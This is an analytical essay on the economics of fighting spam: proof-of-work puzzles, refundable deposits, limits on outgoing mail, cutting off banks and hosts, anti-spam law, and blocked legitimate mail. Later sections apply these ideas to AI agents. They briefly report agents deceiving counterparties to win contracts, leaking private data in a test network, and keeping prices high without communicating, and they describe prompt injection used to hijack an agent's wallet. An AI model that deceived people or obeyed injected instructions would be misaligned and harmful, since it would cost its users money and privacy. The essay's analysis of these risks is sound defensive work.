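Laurie and Clayton first considered spammers who buy their own computers. Each machine costs about $1 a day to run, and the spammer wants another $1 in profit. Spammers had once charged advertisers 0.1 cents per message, and they thought that price could return. At a typical response rate of 0.003%, an advertiser could afford it by making $33 per sale, and a mortgage lead was worth $50. The spammer would need to send 2,000 messages per machine per day to bring in $2 at that price. To keep a machine from sending more than that, each puzzle has to take 43.2 seconds.

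But spammers were already using stolen computers, which cost them almost nothing, so the puzzle has to limit how many messages those computers can send. People sent about 25 billion legitimate emails a day, and the target allowed 250 million spam messages. Divided among a million stolen computers, that is 250 messages each per day, so the puzzle for each message has to take 346 seconds.

Laurie and Clayton compared these limits with the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider:

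| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers steal a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Legitimate senders over the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Legitimate senders over the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The daily figure for bought computers allows for legitimate senders whose machines are four times slower than the spammer's. The hourly figures are higher because a stolen computer can solve puzzles all night, while many people turn on their computer just before sending several emails. A stricter target of one spam message per thousand legitimate ones would be unworkable, because the puzzle would have to limit each stolen machine to 25 messages a day, less than half of what the average computer legitimately sent.

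### Puzzles for suspicious senders

Adam Back suggested in reply that senders solve a puzzle only when they first contact someone. Laurie, in *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004), accepted that this might change the calculation but said it would add many complications. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed requiring puzzles only for messages that a filter suspects are spam.

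*The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (Liu, 2007) gave the most detailed reply. Liu agreed that a uniform puzzle would fail, and proposed hard puzzles for new senders and known spammers, and easier ones for senders with a good record. More than 95% of mail from previously unseen IP addresses was malicious, so it made sense to distrust new senders by default. In his simulation, which used a filter that recognised 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate mail, spammers spent an average of 349 seconds on each message and legitimate senders spent 52 seconds.

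This would meet Laurie and Clayton's target without blocking most legitimate senders. At 52 seconds each, 60 emails take less than an hour of computing. But the scheme depends mostly on the filter, and a provider that can already recognise 99% of spam has much less need for puzzles. A spammer who takes over a computer with a good record also gets the easy puzzles until someone detects the spam. According to an article on CircleID, Dwork herself agreed that hijacked computers had made proof of work unusable.

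### Postage and refundable deposits

Stealing money is harder than stealing computing time, so postage avoids part of this problem. But a flat charge applies equally to welcome and unwelcome messages. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposed a refundable deposit instead. Each recipient sets the amount a stranger must deposit. After reading the message, the recipient either returns the deposit or keeps it, and can exempt the sender from future deposits.

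If the deposit is *D* and the recipient keeps it with probability *p*, the sender's expected cost is *pD*. A sender who expects to annoy most recipients therefore expects to pay much more than one who writes to people likely to be interested. The deposit makes use of what the sender knows about the message and its audience, which isn't available to a filter.

Suppose a sender must attach a 5-cent deposit to each message, which the recipient can keep. A bulk advertiser writes to a million strangers and loses $45,000 because 90% of them keep the deposit. One in 10,000 buys something, at a profit of $50 per sale, so the advertiser earns only $5,000 from sales. An honest person who writes to 20 strangers, one of whom unfairly keeps the deposit, loses 5 cents.

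| | Bulk advertiser | Honest sender |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits put at risk | $50,000 | $1 |
| Deposits lost | $45,000 | $0.05 |
| Income from sales | $5,000 | none |
| Result | −$40,000 | −$0.05 |

The advertiser earns an average of half a cent per message, so a deposit above about 0.56 cents would make this campaign unprofitable. Honest senders would hardly notice a deposit of that size.

Loder and colleagues also showed that deposits can work better than even a perfect filter. Suppose reading an advertisement costs Bob 8 cents' worth of time, but having him read it is worth $1 to the advertiser. A perfect filter blocks the advertisement because Bob would rather not read it. If Bob can keep a 20-cent deposit, both of them gain. But deposits don't do better for every mix of messages, and in the model some recipients set their deposits too high and discourage useful mail.

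Recipients might also keep every deposit, including those from people they were glad to hear from. Loder and colleagues suggest several reasons to return a deposit, such as to show interest in further contact or to earn a reputation that attracts other senders. If the money went to charity instead, recipients would gain nothing by claiming it unfairly.

John Levine thought the practical problems were much worse. In *Attention Bonds* (2008), he pointed out that fraudsters could set up fake banks to guarantee deposits that they would never pay. They could also trick people into writing to them and keep the deposits. Levine estimated that even if only one email in a hundred needed a deposit, the system would have to handle roughly a thousand times as many payments as PayPal, which then handled about 500,000 a day. He added that $2 could be a large part of a week's disposable income for someone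 at an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, who might not have a bank account.

### Why nobody wanted to go first

Suppose 1% of senders attach a puzzle solution or a deposit. A recipient who rejects all other mail loses 99% of their legitimate messages, so hardly anyone will do that. But if recipients accept mail with neither, senders have little reason to attach one. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman called this a "catch-22" because a payment system has to be widespread to succeed, and people adopt it only if they expect it to succeed.

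Back tried to get around this by having filters count a solved puzzle in a message's favour. This could keep them from blocking legitimate mail, without blocking other mail just because it lacked a solution. Microsoft included puzzles in Outlook 2007, the first large-scale use of the idea in email. But good filters and safe lists already delivered most legitimate mail, so a solution added little. The next version no longer produced solutions, according to Microsoft's *Discontinued features and modified functionality in Outlook 2010*.

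Charging only bulk senders is easier, because a large provider can do it alone. In 2006 AOL and Yahoo planned to sell bulk senders direct access to inboxes. Van Alstyne predicted in BU Today's *How to kill spam dead in its tracks* that this would reduce deceptive mail but increase unsolicited advertising. That seems plausible, since the provider gets the money while the recipient still has to deal with the advertisement.

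### Limits on outgoing mail

Providers had more success when they imposed costs on their own users. A provider can do this without anyone else's agreement, and it benefits because its users' spam harms its reputation. Closing accounts only after complaints wasn't enough. One spammer used 343 stolen identities at the internet provider EarthLink to send almost a billion messages before the company caught him.

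Goodman and Rounthwaite (2004), in *Stopping Outgoing Spam*, calculated what it would take to make such accounts unprofitable. If a provider closes an account after one complaint, and one spam message in 1,000 leads to a complaint, a spammer can send about 1,000 messages per account. The average cost of a message is therefore

cost of an account × probability of a complaint.

A low daily limit hardly changes a spammer's cost per message. If the provider halves the limit, the account lasts about twice as long and sends the same amount of spam. Making it easier for recipients to complain works better. If twice as many complain, each account sends half as much spam, so the cost per message doubles.

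Solving a captcha cost about 2 cents in American labour. Goodman and Rounthwaite compared three ways of charging new users, with the following results:

| Requirement for a new account | Spammer's cost per million messages |
|---|---|
| One captcha at sign-up | $20 |
| One captcha per 100 messages, for the first 1,000 | $120 |
| A single payment of $1 | $500 |

Spammers reportedly charged or earned between $25 and $500 per million messages, so a captcha at sign-up cost them too little to stop them. Ten captchas spread over the first 1,000 messages cost a spammer six times as much per message as they cost a legitimate user who eventually sends 10,000. The $1 figure for a single payment is based on a limit of 400 messages a day and a two-day delay before complaints take effect.

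These costs changed over time. A decade later, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues listed human captcha solving at $0.70 per thousand in *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*. By Goodman and Rounthwaite's formula, a captcha at sign-up would then add only 70 cents to the cost of a million messages. Phone-verified accounts sold for 10 to 100 times as much as other accounts. If an ordinary account cost 0.8 cents, as Yahoo accounts did, verified accounts would cost $80 to $800 per million messages by the same formula.

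Fraudsters then looked for cheap telephone numbers. For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy (2014) bought 4,695 verified Google accounts and studied a random sample of 300,000 more. Sellers were getting numbers from free internet telephone services, and the price of verified accounts fell by 30% to 40% until Google penalised the telephone carriers that sellers abused most. Google also limits how many accounts can be created with each number, according to its *Verify your account*. Requiring a telephone number puts a price on abuse, but this works only if the provider keeps checking what abusers actually pay.

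In 2007, Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman judged economic measures against outgoing spam "surprisingly successful", though the measures didn't stop it completely. Microsoft's *Spamhaus lists Microsoft as a spam-friendly ISP* acknowledges that botnets were still opening free Hotmail accounts and Spamhaus had ranked the company fifth among the worst providers.

Internet providers can also stop infected home computers from sending mail directly to other people's servers by restricting port 25, the network channel that mail servers use. Brazil's internet steering committee, CGI.br, launched a programme to do this in 2005. Its *ブラジルが世界のスパム発信元ワースト10から外れる* (2013) reports that in 2009 Brazil had more than a million addresses on one large blocklist, 17% of the total and the most of any country. By 2013 it had fewer than 110,000, or 2%, and ranked 18th.

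This was a great improvement for Brazil, but judging by the same figures, the whole list shrank only from about 5.9 million to 5.5 million addresses. Spammers may have moved to other countries, or infections there may have grown for other reasons. A provider can clean up its own network and protect its reputation while spam worldwide falls by much less.

### Charging crawlers

Websites can also make visitors' computers do extra work without waiting for others to adopt the same system. Anubis, a free program that the developer Xe Iaso released in January 2025, makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle like Hashcash's before it shows the page. Browsers can solve the puzzle without new software, so many small sites started using Anubis against AI companies' crawlers.

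The computation costs a crawler's operator very little. A puzzle that requires 16 zero bits takes 65,536 tries on average. If a rented processor core makes five million tries a second and costs 5 cents an hour, a million puzzles cost about 18 cents. Anubis probably worked at first because many simple crawlers couldn't run the puzzle's code. In August 2025 the code-hosting service Codeberg reported that crawlers had learned to solve the puzzles. A site can make the puzzles harder, but people with old phones would then wait longer, which is the problem Laurie and Clayton found in email.

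A charge in money can be much higher without slowing anyone down. In July 2025 Cloudflare began a private test of Pay Per Crawl, which lets a website set a price per page. A crawler that hasn't agreed to pay receives the price and the standard "Payment Required" code. If it accepts, Cloudflare bills its operator and pays the website. At a tenth of a cent per page, copying ten million pages would cost $10,000, while having an agent read ten pages for a user would cost a cent.

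But a website can only charge a crawler it recognises. An operator that passes its crawler off as an ordinary browser pays nothing, and Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows how hard such a disguise can be to detect. Charging can therefore supplement blocking but not replace it.

### Do agents revive the idea?

People dislike deciding whether a page or a message is worth a third of a cent. An agent can make thousands of such decisions within a budget, and its user could authorise the total in advance with a signed mandate. Card payments often carry a fixed fee of around 30 cents, which makes a one-cent charge pointless, but more suitable systems already exist. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402, in which an agent receives a price from a website, signs a payment in digital dollars and repeats its request. Early use of x402 is weak evidence of demand, because much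 of a surge in October 2025 came from people buying a speculative token called PING.

Agents thus remove one of Levine's objections, that a person has to log in and approve each payment. They may also make adoption easier. Meta could require a deposit from any unknown agent that contacts a Muse agent, and millions of users would have the system on the same day. But the deposit would also have to apply to the user's ordinary email, or spammers would send email instead.

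A deposit would work quite well against the pitches from iLands. A 5-cent deposit that 90% of recipients keep would raise the cost of a message from 2.5 cents to 7 cents, so an agent selling a $20 service would need one sale per 286 messages to break even, instead of one per 800. Small charges could also stop agents from flooding a shared system with retries. At a hundredth of a cent each, the 2.4 million requests in Anthropic's job-queue experiment would have cost $240.

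Fraud is much harder to deter with deposits. If a deception earns $2,000 and works on one recipient in 1,000, each delivered message earns $2 on average. If 90% of recipients keep the deposit, making the fraud unprofitable takes a deposit of more than $2.22, about 400 times the amount that stopped the bulk advertiser. Our honest sender with 20 messages would have to put up more than $44.

Even small deposits can exclude people and agents with little money. Tenner, the agent that wrote to Bruce Schneier, started with too little money to post the $13.27 stake required for the only job that suited it. A large company wouldn't notice such a stake. A marketplace could waive the deposit for agents with a good record, but that doesn't help newcomers. It could also let newcomers earn their deposit through small, supervised jobs, though they would have to wait.

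Attackers may not have to use their own money either. Just as spammers stole computing time, someone who hijacks an agent through prompt injection could spend the money in its wallet. A $10 allowance would cover 200 deposits of 5 cents. The owner is more likely to notice missing money than a puzzle running in the background, so immediate alerts would help. Levine's warning about people who collect deposits dishonestly also becomes more serious. A fake job advertisement that attracted 10,000 agents could earn its author $500 in 5-cent deposits.

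The approach that worked for outgoing mail avoids several of these problems. A platform such as iLands could take a $1 deposit when a user creates an agent and keep it if a recipient complains. If one recipient in ten complains, the average pitch costs an extra 10 cents, four times what the agent spends on tokens. If nobody complains, the user pays nothing extra. Recipients can't profit from false complaints, because the platform keeps the money. Someone who runs an agent on a laptop would avoid the platform's charge, but the agent would still need a mailbox, and the mailbox provider can set its own limits.

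## Cutting off money and hosting, and the role of law

Limits on outgoing mail raise a spammer's costs only at the provider that imposes them. But a spammer who sells something depends on other businesses to host a website, process payments and supply the goods. If only a few companies provide one of these services, it is a chokepoint, and cutting spammers off there could hurt many of them at once.

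### What one sale needed

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) traces a single order from the email to the delivery. On October 27, 2010, the Grum botnet sent an advertisement for Viagra. Its link used a domain registered nine days earlier through a Russian company. A name server in China directed the buyer's browser to a machine in Brazil, which displayed a shop called Pharmacy Express. The payment page came from a machine in Turkey. A bank in Baku, Azerbaijan, collected the money, and ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai, India.

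The spammer did very little of this. Pharmacy Express belonged to a Russian affiliate programme, a business that provided the shop, took the payments and arranged delivery. Such programmes typically paid spammers a 30% to 50% commission on each sale. Many spammers could therefore depend on the same programme, and the same bank, without knowing each other.

### Shutting down hosts and botnets

The first big attempts to cut spammers off targeted hosting. McColo, a hosting company in California, rented servers to people who controlled botnets, and complaints about it had achieved nothing. The *Washington Post* showed the results of an investigation to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and both disconnected it on November 11, 2008. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that this took the controllers of six major botnets offline, so the infected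 computers still worked but no longer received orders.

Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* reports that attempts to deliver spam fell by about 60% after the shutdown. Other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%, probably because some companies counted only the spam left after their blocklists had refused most botnet mail. Clayton's figures from a British internet provider show that the effect was uneven. On some days before the shutdown, the provider refused 900,000 messages to nonexistent addresses, and afterwards it refused about 50,000 a day. Blocklists also caught a smaller share of the remaining spam. The botnets had been sending much of the spam that was easiest to stop, so people with good filters may have noticed little change.

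McColo got back online four days later through a company that resold internet access. The connection lasted only a few hours, but the botnets used it to send spam again. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reports that spam had returned to its old level by the second half of March, after growing an average of 1.2% a day that quarter. At that rate, recovering from a 60% fall takes 77 days.

Later shutdowns bought even less time, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010):

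| Company disconnected | Time until spam recovered |
|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | about four months |
| 3FN, 2009 | less than a month |
| Real Host, 2009 | two days |

In 2009, Google suspected that spammers were building sturdier botnets to avoid a repeat of the McColo shutdown. By 2010, it judged that a spammer who lost one botnet could buy or rent another.

In March 2011, Microsoft tried to disable the whole Rustock botnet at once. Rustock controlled about a million infected computers, and a single one could send 240,000 spam messages a day. The infected computers found their controllers through fixed IP addresses, so Microsoft planned to cut off those addresses before the operators could give the computers new ones (*Taking Down Botnets*, 2011). With a court order and the help of US Marshals, Microsoft seized servers from five hosting companies in seven cities. Dutch police helped dismantle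 controllers abroad, and a Chinese agency helped block domains that Rustock could have used as a replacement.

After the takedown of the Rustock botnet, spam fell from about 52 billion messages a day to 33 billion within a week, according to eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011). But the total for March was down only about 2%, because other botnets sent more. The longer-term results were better. eWeek's *Rustock Botnet Size Nearly Halved Since Server Takedown* reports that the number of infected computers fell from over 1.6 million to just over 700,000 by June. Microsoft's *Spam levels still lower a year after Rustock* (2012) gives a different company's count, which put spam at 94 billion messages a day a year after the takedown, compared with 150 billion just before it.

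Rustock's removal can't explain all of this, because spam had been declining since 2010. Krebs on Security (2011) dates a sharp fall to early October 2010, shortly after the closure of Spamit, an affiliate programme that paid spammers to advertise online pharmacies. By the end of December, Rustock had almost stopped sending spam, although Microsoft had not yet acted against its servers. Its operators used the infected computers to produce fake clicks on advertisements instead, then returned to pharmacy spam around January 10.

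The timing suggests that losing the people who pay spammers can reduce spam as much as losing servers, although the computers could still be used for other abuse. Neither kind of loss was permanent, and Cisco's *spam hits three year high water mark* reports that spam later rose to its highest level since late 2010.

### Three banks

Levchenko and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that had the fewest substitutes. Over three months in 2010, they collected nearly a billion links from spam, partly by running copies of botnet software under their control. Their software visited the linked websites, grouped similar pages and matched them to affiliate programmes that sold medicines, imitation luxury goods or pirated software. The researchers then placed more than 100 orders and, for 76 of them, learned which bank had received the money.

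Only 13 banks appeared in the test purchases. The researchers weighted each programme by the amount of spam that advertised it, and found that three banks handled the payments for over 95% of spam-advertised goods. Azerigazbank in Baku alone accounted for more than 60%. These percentages are shares of spam, not of sales, and they assume that all shops in a programme used the same bank. This held in the test purchases with only two exceptions.

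Domains were also quite concentrated, since one Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of those in the spam. But a spammer could easily go elsewhere:

| What a sale needed | Available suppliers | Cost or time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Infected computers | millions of machines | $5 to $200 per thousand |
| Domain | about 900 accredited registrars | under $1 in bulk |
| Web hosting | thousands of companies | from $30 a month |
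| Merchant bank | 13 seen in the study | days or weeks |
| Goods | 13 suppliers seen, probably many more | not measured |

A bank account was harder to replace because the bank is responsible for what the merchant does. When a customer disputes a card payment and the merchant has disappeared, the merchant's bank has to cover the refund. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains how banks protect themselves. They examine new merchants before accepting them, and many refuse risky businesses. Banks that accept risky businesses may charge them 10% of sales or more, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop, and commonly hold back 10% of their revenue for 90 to 180 days. A company that rents out a server for $30 a month takes on no comparable liability, so it has less reason to ask who the customer is.

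Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering for another four months. Many programmes changed banks, but only one new bank appeared. The researchers proposed that banks issuing cards to American customers should refuse certain payments to a list of banks. Investigators could update the list with a few test purchases, faster than a merchant could open a new account. This would reverse the usual situation in spam filtering, where the spammer can change a message faster than the defender can respond.

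### When brands and card networks acted

In June 2011, Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk and raised the fines for banks that broke its rules. Around the same time, brand owners and card networks set up a faster way to handle complaints. A company could buy a counterfeit of its own product from a suspicious shop and report the sale. The card network would then identify the shop's bank, which had to act or pay a fine.

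McCoy and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programmes for about two years. They tried to place 676 orders, of which 429 went through, and obtained records of roughly 170 complaints. Whenever a merchant account disappeared, they checked what happened to their next order from the same programme:

| Next order | Accounts with no complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
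| Went through another bank | 45% | 69% |
| No more successful orders | 18% | 21% |

A complaint thus usually coincided with a change of bank, but it barely changed how often orders stopped altogether. Pharmacy orders stopped slightly less often after a complaint (13%) than without one (18%). For software sellers, the figures were 38% and 18%, though only 16 software accounts had complaints.

The software sellers' own statements are better evidence that the pressure on them worked. Starting in November 2011, one large software company complained about every programme that sold its products and then about each new account. The operators of one programme, OEMPay, told their affiliates to stop sending customers because its bank had stopped working. Someone on a Russian forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the trade's term for counterfeit software), and wrote a week later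 that all such programmes had closed. The complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and most of those programmes survived.

Persistence mattered because repeated account closures cut a merchant's income, and faster closures cut it further. Suppose a merchant loses its account after four weeks, forfeits the 10% its bank has held back, and needs two weeks to open another. It can sell two-thirds of the time and keeps 90% of the money, so its income falls to 60% of what it was. If the brand owner finds each new account within one week, the merchant can sell only a third of the time and its income falls to 30%. The merchant still has to pay for goods and spammers' commissions out of that. Each test purchase costs the brand owner a few tens of dollars, while the money held back by the bank could exceed $1 million.

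Merchants adapted to this too. Fourteen pharmacy programmes telephoned customers to check their orders, and some demanded a copy of an identity document. These checks made undercover purchases harder but drove away customers. One affiliate reported that only about 10% of orders now went through. Two software programmes kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products and selling brands whose owners had not complained. Pharmacies increasingly disguised their payments as sales of cosmetics or groceries. The share of payments with a false category rose from about 10% in 2010 to nearly 70% in the last two months of the study.

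A few sellers tried other ways to get paid, such as PayPal and Bitcoin, apparently without much success because customers wanted to use their cards. Payment pressure also seems to have worked outside the spam business. Park (2016) found in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* that this pressure could limit services that sell denial-of-service attacks.

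### Laws against spam

The US CAN-SPAM Act, in force since January 2004, allows unsolicited advertising but requires senders to identify themselves truthfully, avoid misleading subject lines and stop writing to people who opt out. The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and internet providers can enforce it, but recipients can't sue under it.

Kigerl (2009), in *CAN SPAM Act*, examined almost 2.1 million spam messages from 1998 to 2008 and found that the law had no observable effect on the amount of spam. The number of messages from US addresses didn't change either. After the law took effect, compliance fell for one of the three rules he tested and stayed the same for the other two. He also cites a smaller study by Grimes, in which 14.3% of spam complied with the law six months after it took effect and only 5.7% complied after two years.

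Prosecutions may have reduced spam more than the law's existence did. In *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, Kigerl (2015) compared 5.5 million spam messages with monthly news reports of enforcement. When more trials were under way or more spammers were convicted, less spam arrived the following month. Fines were not associated with less spam. Spam was lower when spammers spent more total time in detention, but higher when more articles mentioned detentions. Kigerl suggests that short detentions made the punishment look trivial.

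That explanation is speculative, since reporters may also cover more arrests when spam is increasing. It is also hard to separate the effect of trials from that of other events, such as McColo and Rustock going offline, which both happened during the period the study covers. Still, it makes sense that a fine would do little to a spammer who earns a lot and hides the money, whereas a prison sentence stops the spammer from working.

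Canada's law, which took effect in July 2014, is stricter because it requires senders to have consent. In less than a year, spam sent from Canada fell by 37% and all email to Canadians by 29%, according to figures from the security company Cloudmark in Infosecurity Magazine's *Spam Plummets 37% in Canada*. Spam's share of Canadians' email hardly changed, according to MarTech's *Sad To See You Go*, so the amount of spam they received would also have fallen by about 29%. The article nevertheless concludes that the law had not yet protected them. Without figures from a similar country, we can't tell how much of these declines was due to the law, especially since 53% of Canadians' spam came from the United States.

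The fall in ordinary email is easier to attribute to the law. Cloudmark's analyst thought companies had stopped sending marketing that wasn't technically spam but lacked the required consent. An executive at the anti-spam company MailChannels similarly said in ITBusiness.ca that foreign spammers seemed undeterred, but anyone in a "grey area" was taking steps to avoid trouble after the first two fines.

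Some outright spammers may have left Canada or shut down as well. According to ISED's government page *Canada's anti-spam legislation*, Canada had seven of the world's 100 largest spamming organisations in 2014 and none by 2019, though the page doesn't show where they went.

### Chokepoints for AI agents

Someone who uses agents for abuse needs different services from a spammer. The following are rough estimates of how hard each one would be to replace:

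| Service | Number of suppliers | Time to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Best commercial AI models | a few | minutes, if another provider accepts the customer |
| Open-weight models | many, and anyone can keep a copy | none once downloaded |
| Hosting | thousands, plus home computers | minutes or hours |
| Card payments | two main networks, few willing banks | days or weeks |
| Payments in digital dollars | a few issuers, unlimited wallets | seconds for a new wallet |
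| Large marketplaces | a few | minutes for an account, months for a good record |

Model providers are only a partial chokepoint. They can see what a customer's agents are doing, compare it with other customers' activity and close the account, but the abuser can then switch to an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the developer's permission, and nobody can recall the copies. An abuser who loses access to the best models can therefore keep operating with some loss of quality. That loss matters for a fraud that requires a long, convincing negotiation, but much less for short messages sent in bulk.

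People who run agents can replace their hosting as easily as spammers could, and probably more easily, because an agent can run on a laptop. A platform that provides everything in one place, such as iLands, is an exception, because its host could have stopped all its agents' emails at once. Cutting off the host works only against people who find such a platform convenient enough to stay on it.

Card payments remain the best place to cut off a fraudulent shop that sells to agents. A defender can make test purchases more easily than McCoy's team could, because an agent can place hundreds of orders under different names. The merchant can still ask for identity documents to keep investigators out. When pharmacies did this, people abandoned their orders, but a careless shopping agent might send the document without asking its user, so the merchant would lose fewer sales.

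Agents also weaken the chokepoint by making digital currency easier to pay with. Counterfeit software sellers couldn't survive on Bitcoin, partly because few customers knew how to use it, but an agent with a wallet of digital dollars can pay without its user learning anything new. These transfers are normally final, whereas card networks let customers dispute a payment months later. The company that issues the currency can freeze a wallet, but usually too late to stop a thief who empties it within minutes.

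The company that runs the buyer's agent could take over some of the banks' role. Levchenko and colleagues wanted banks to refuse payments on behalf of their American cardholders. Meta could similarly stop all Muse agents from paying a wallet or shop with a record of fraud, and delay payments to any payee that no Muse agent has paid before. A one-day delay would give early victims time to complain, but it would also slow honest new shops. It therefore makes more sense for large payments than small ones.

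None of this helps if the attacker wants information instead of money. In Microsoft Research's test network, agents revealed medical schedules and private conversations without paying anyone. An attacker who uses prompt injection to collect such data needs only an email account or a web page, both of which are easy to replace.

### Who answers for an agent's acts

US law already allows agents to make binding deals. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The act was written in 1999, when such programs followed fixed rules, and it leaves room to dispute deals made by an agent that misunderstood its instructions or fell for a stranger's lie.

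Credit card rules leave a similar gap. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but a bank could argue that someone who gave an agent the card had authorised its purchases. A spending limit or signed mandate would help show what the user had allowed.

Companies have had little success in blaming the software. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$800. Since January 1, 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The person suing still has to prove the rest of the case.

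It is harder to say who is legally responsible for the emails from iLands. CAN-SPAM applies to whoever "initiates" a commercial message, which includes anyone who pays or induces someone else to send it. The act exempts companies that only pass along a message automatically, provided that "another person" chose the recipients. Tang said that no human had orchestrated the emails. If the agents chose the recipients, no person did, and iLands might not qualify for the exemption. The users who created the agents might also be responsible, because they set the agents up to find paying customers. A court would have to decide, but few recipients of a $20 offer will persuade a regulator to bring the case.

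A prosecutor in a US fraud case must prove intent, which is difficult if an owner told an agent only to win more contracts and the agent started lying, as happened in Ying and colleagues' experiment. The Federal Trade Commission, however, can show that a business practice was deceptive without proving intent. A business would therefore have good reason to check what its agent tells customers, even if it never asked the agent to lie.

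In 2026, courts ruled on shopping agents in Amazon's case against Perplexity. The rulings concern who accessed Amazon's website and don't settle who pays when an agent deceives someone or agrees to a bad deal.

### When the abuser is a lawful firm

Much of the harm that agents do to each other's principals will come from ordinary businesses. A retailer's agent may push a weaker agent into paying $7.90 for something the retailer would have sold for $4. Several sellers' agents may keep prices 22% above the competitive level without communicating. These businesses have respectable banks, and their customers receive what they ordered, so few customers will dispute payments.

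The complaints in McCoy and colleagues' study worked because a brand owner could be certain that a shop had no right to sell its product. Nobody can be as certain that a price was too high or a sales pitch too insistent. Letting card networks decide such questions would also be unwise, since losing card payments could close a lawful shop before anyone had heard its side.

The law should work better here than it did against spammers, because a retailer has an address, assets that a court can seize and a business it wants to keep. In Canada, such companies changed their behaviour after a new law and two fines, while foreign spammers apparently carried on. Kigerl's finding that fines didn't reduce spam is based largely on people who were already breaking the law and were hard to find, so it is weak evidence about how a large retailer would respond.

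Lawful firms may still try to distance themselves from abuse by hiring others to do it. Some pharmacy programmes claimed that they forbade spam and that spammers had stolen their website designs. Levchenko and colleagues ordered from the official websites of two large programmes and compared these orders with orders from spam-advertised sites. The bank, order-number format and confirmation emails were the same. Similarly, if agents make false claims about a product, a regulator could buy it through test agents and trace who receives the money.

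## What legitimate users paid

Canada's anti-spam law reduced ordinary email along with spam, and most other defences also burdened people who had never sent spam. Some lost messages to filters, others spent time on technical standards to keep their mail from disappearing, and many organisations stopped running their own mail servers.

### Lost messages

Virus Bulletin, which tests security products, measures how much spam filters catch and how much good mail they block. The table gives four results from Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025) for December and from Virus Bulletin's test in June of that year:

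| Filter | Spam caught | Good mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender, December | 99.992% | 0.00% |
| Coro, December | 99.758% | 0.38% |
| NoSpamProxy, June | 99.962% | 0.00% |
| Rspamd, June | 91.003% | 0.16% |

In June 2026, Virus Bulletin found that Bitdefender caught 99.982% of spam and again blocked no good mail. Coro and Rspamd blocked more good mail than the leaders and also let more spam through, so their users lost good mail without getting better protection. At an office where 100 people each get 50 good messages a day, a filter that wrongly blocks 0.38% of good mail would block 19 of those messages a day.

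A filter that scores 0.00% by blocking none of the 2,000 good messages in a test could still have a true rate of around 0.15%. An average also doesn't show whose mail is lost. A filter that blocks 0.1% of good mail might block an occasional message from any sender, or everything from one sender in 1,000. Blocking by IP address tends to concentrate the losses on a few senders, who may not be able to reach some recipients at all.

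### Innocent neighbours

Internet providers often give a customer's old IP address to someone else, or put many customers behind a single address. A blocklist entry for a spammer can therefore affect people who have nothing to do with spam. Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, examined 151 public blocklists and found reused addresses on 53% to 60% of them. They estimated that, in the worst cases, a reused address could affect 78 legitimate users, or stay listed for 44 days.

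Blocklists can also harm legitimate users outside email. APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020), by one of the same researchers, describes people who couldn't open websites hosted by Cloudflare because they shared an address with someone on a blocklist. Cloudflare advised them to get a new address, which is impossible or too expensive for some people. The researchers also surveyed 65 network operators, and 70% said they typically used a blocklist of their own. Users can't check whether they are on a private list, as they can with a public one.

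Some providers block whole ranges of addresses. Hackaday (2022) explains that this takes much less computing than examining each message, and that anyone who runs a mail server should expect to be caught in such a block sooner or later. If a provider blocks 256 neighbouring addresses because of one spammer, it also blocks mail from up to 255 other users. But if it blocks only the spammer's address, the spammer can rent the one next to it.

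### Running a small mail server

The operator of a small server often can't find out why mail goes missing. Juvonen, who used his own server for personal email, asked a large provider to review his case. It advised him to "ensure that the unsubscribe process is visible", which makes no sense for personal messages. He also signed up for the diagnostic tools that Google and Microsoft offer senders, but they showed him no data because he sent too little mail.

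Berezin writes in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (2026) that new mail servers have trouble getting their mail accepted at scale. A reader who runs two servers for his family commented that Gmail usually marks his mail as spam and that Hotmail says he is on a blocklist. Berezin replied that the blocklist in such cases is almost always Microsoft's internal one. Microsoft has a form for requesting removal, but he warned that "sometimes you get silence or a canned reply".

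By contrast, a Hacker News commenter who had run a mail server for about 35 years, with hardly any maintenance, said that mail to Google and Microsoft tends to arrive. The commenter also noted that Berezin works for a direct marketing company, which might benefit from having only two big providers to deal with. Both accounts could be accurate, because a server that has used the same address for decades has a long record, while a new one may inherit a bad record from the address's last user.

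Standards add to the work. *Not that Simple* (Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues, 2022) counted 481 published documents on email standards, up from fewer than 100 two decades earlier. Many of these have nothing to do with spam, and no operator needs all of them. But keeping up is harder for a small company, which may have only one technician with other duties, than for a large provider that can employ specialists.

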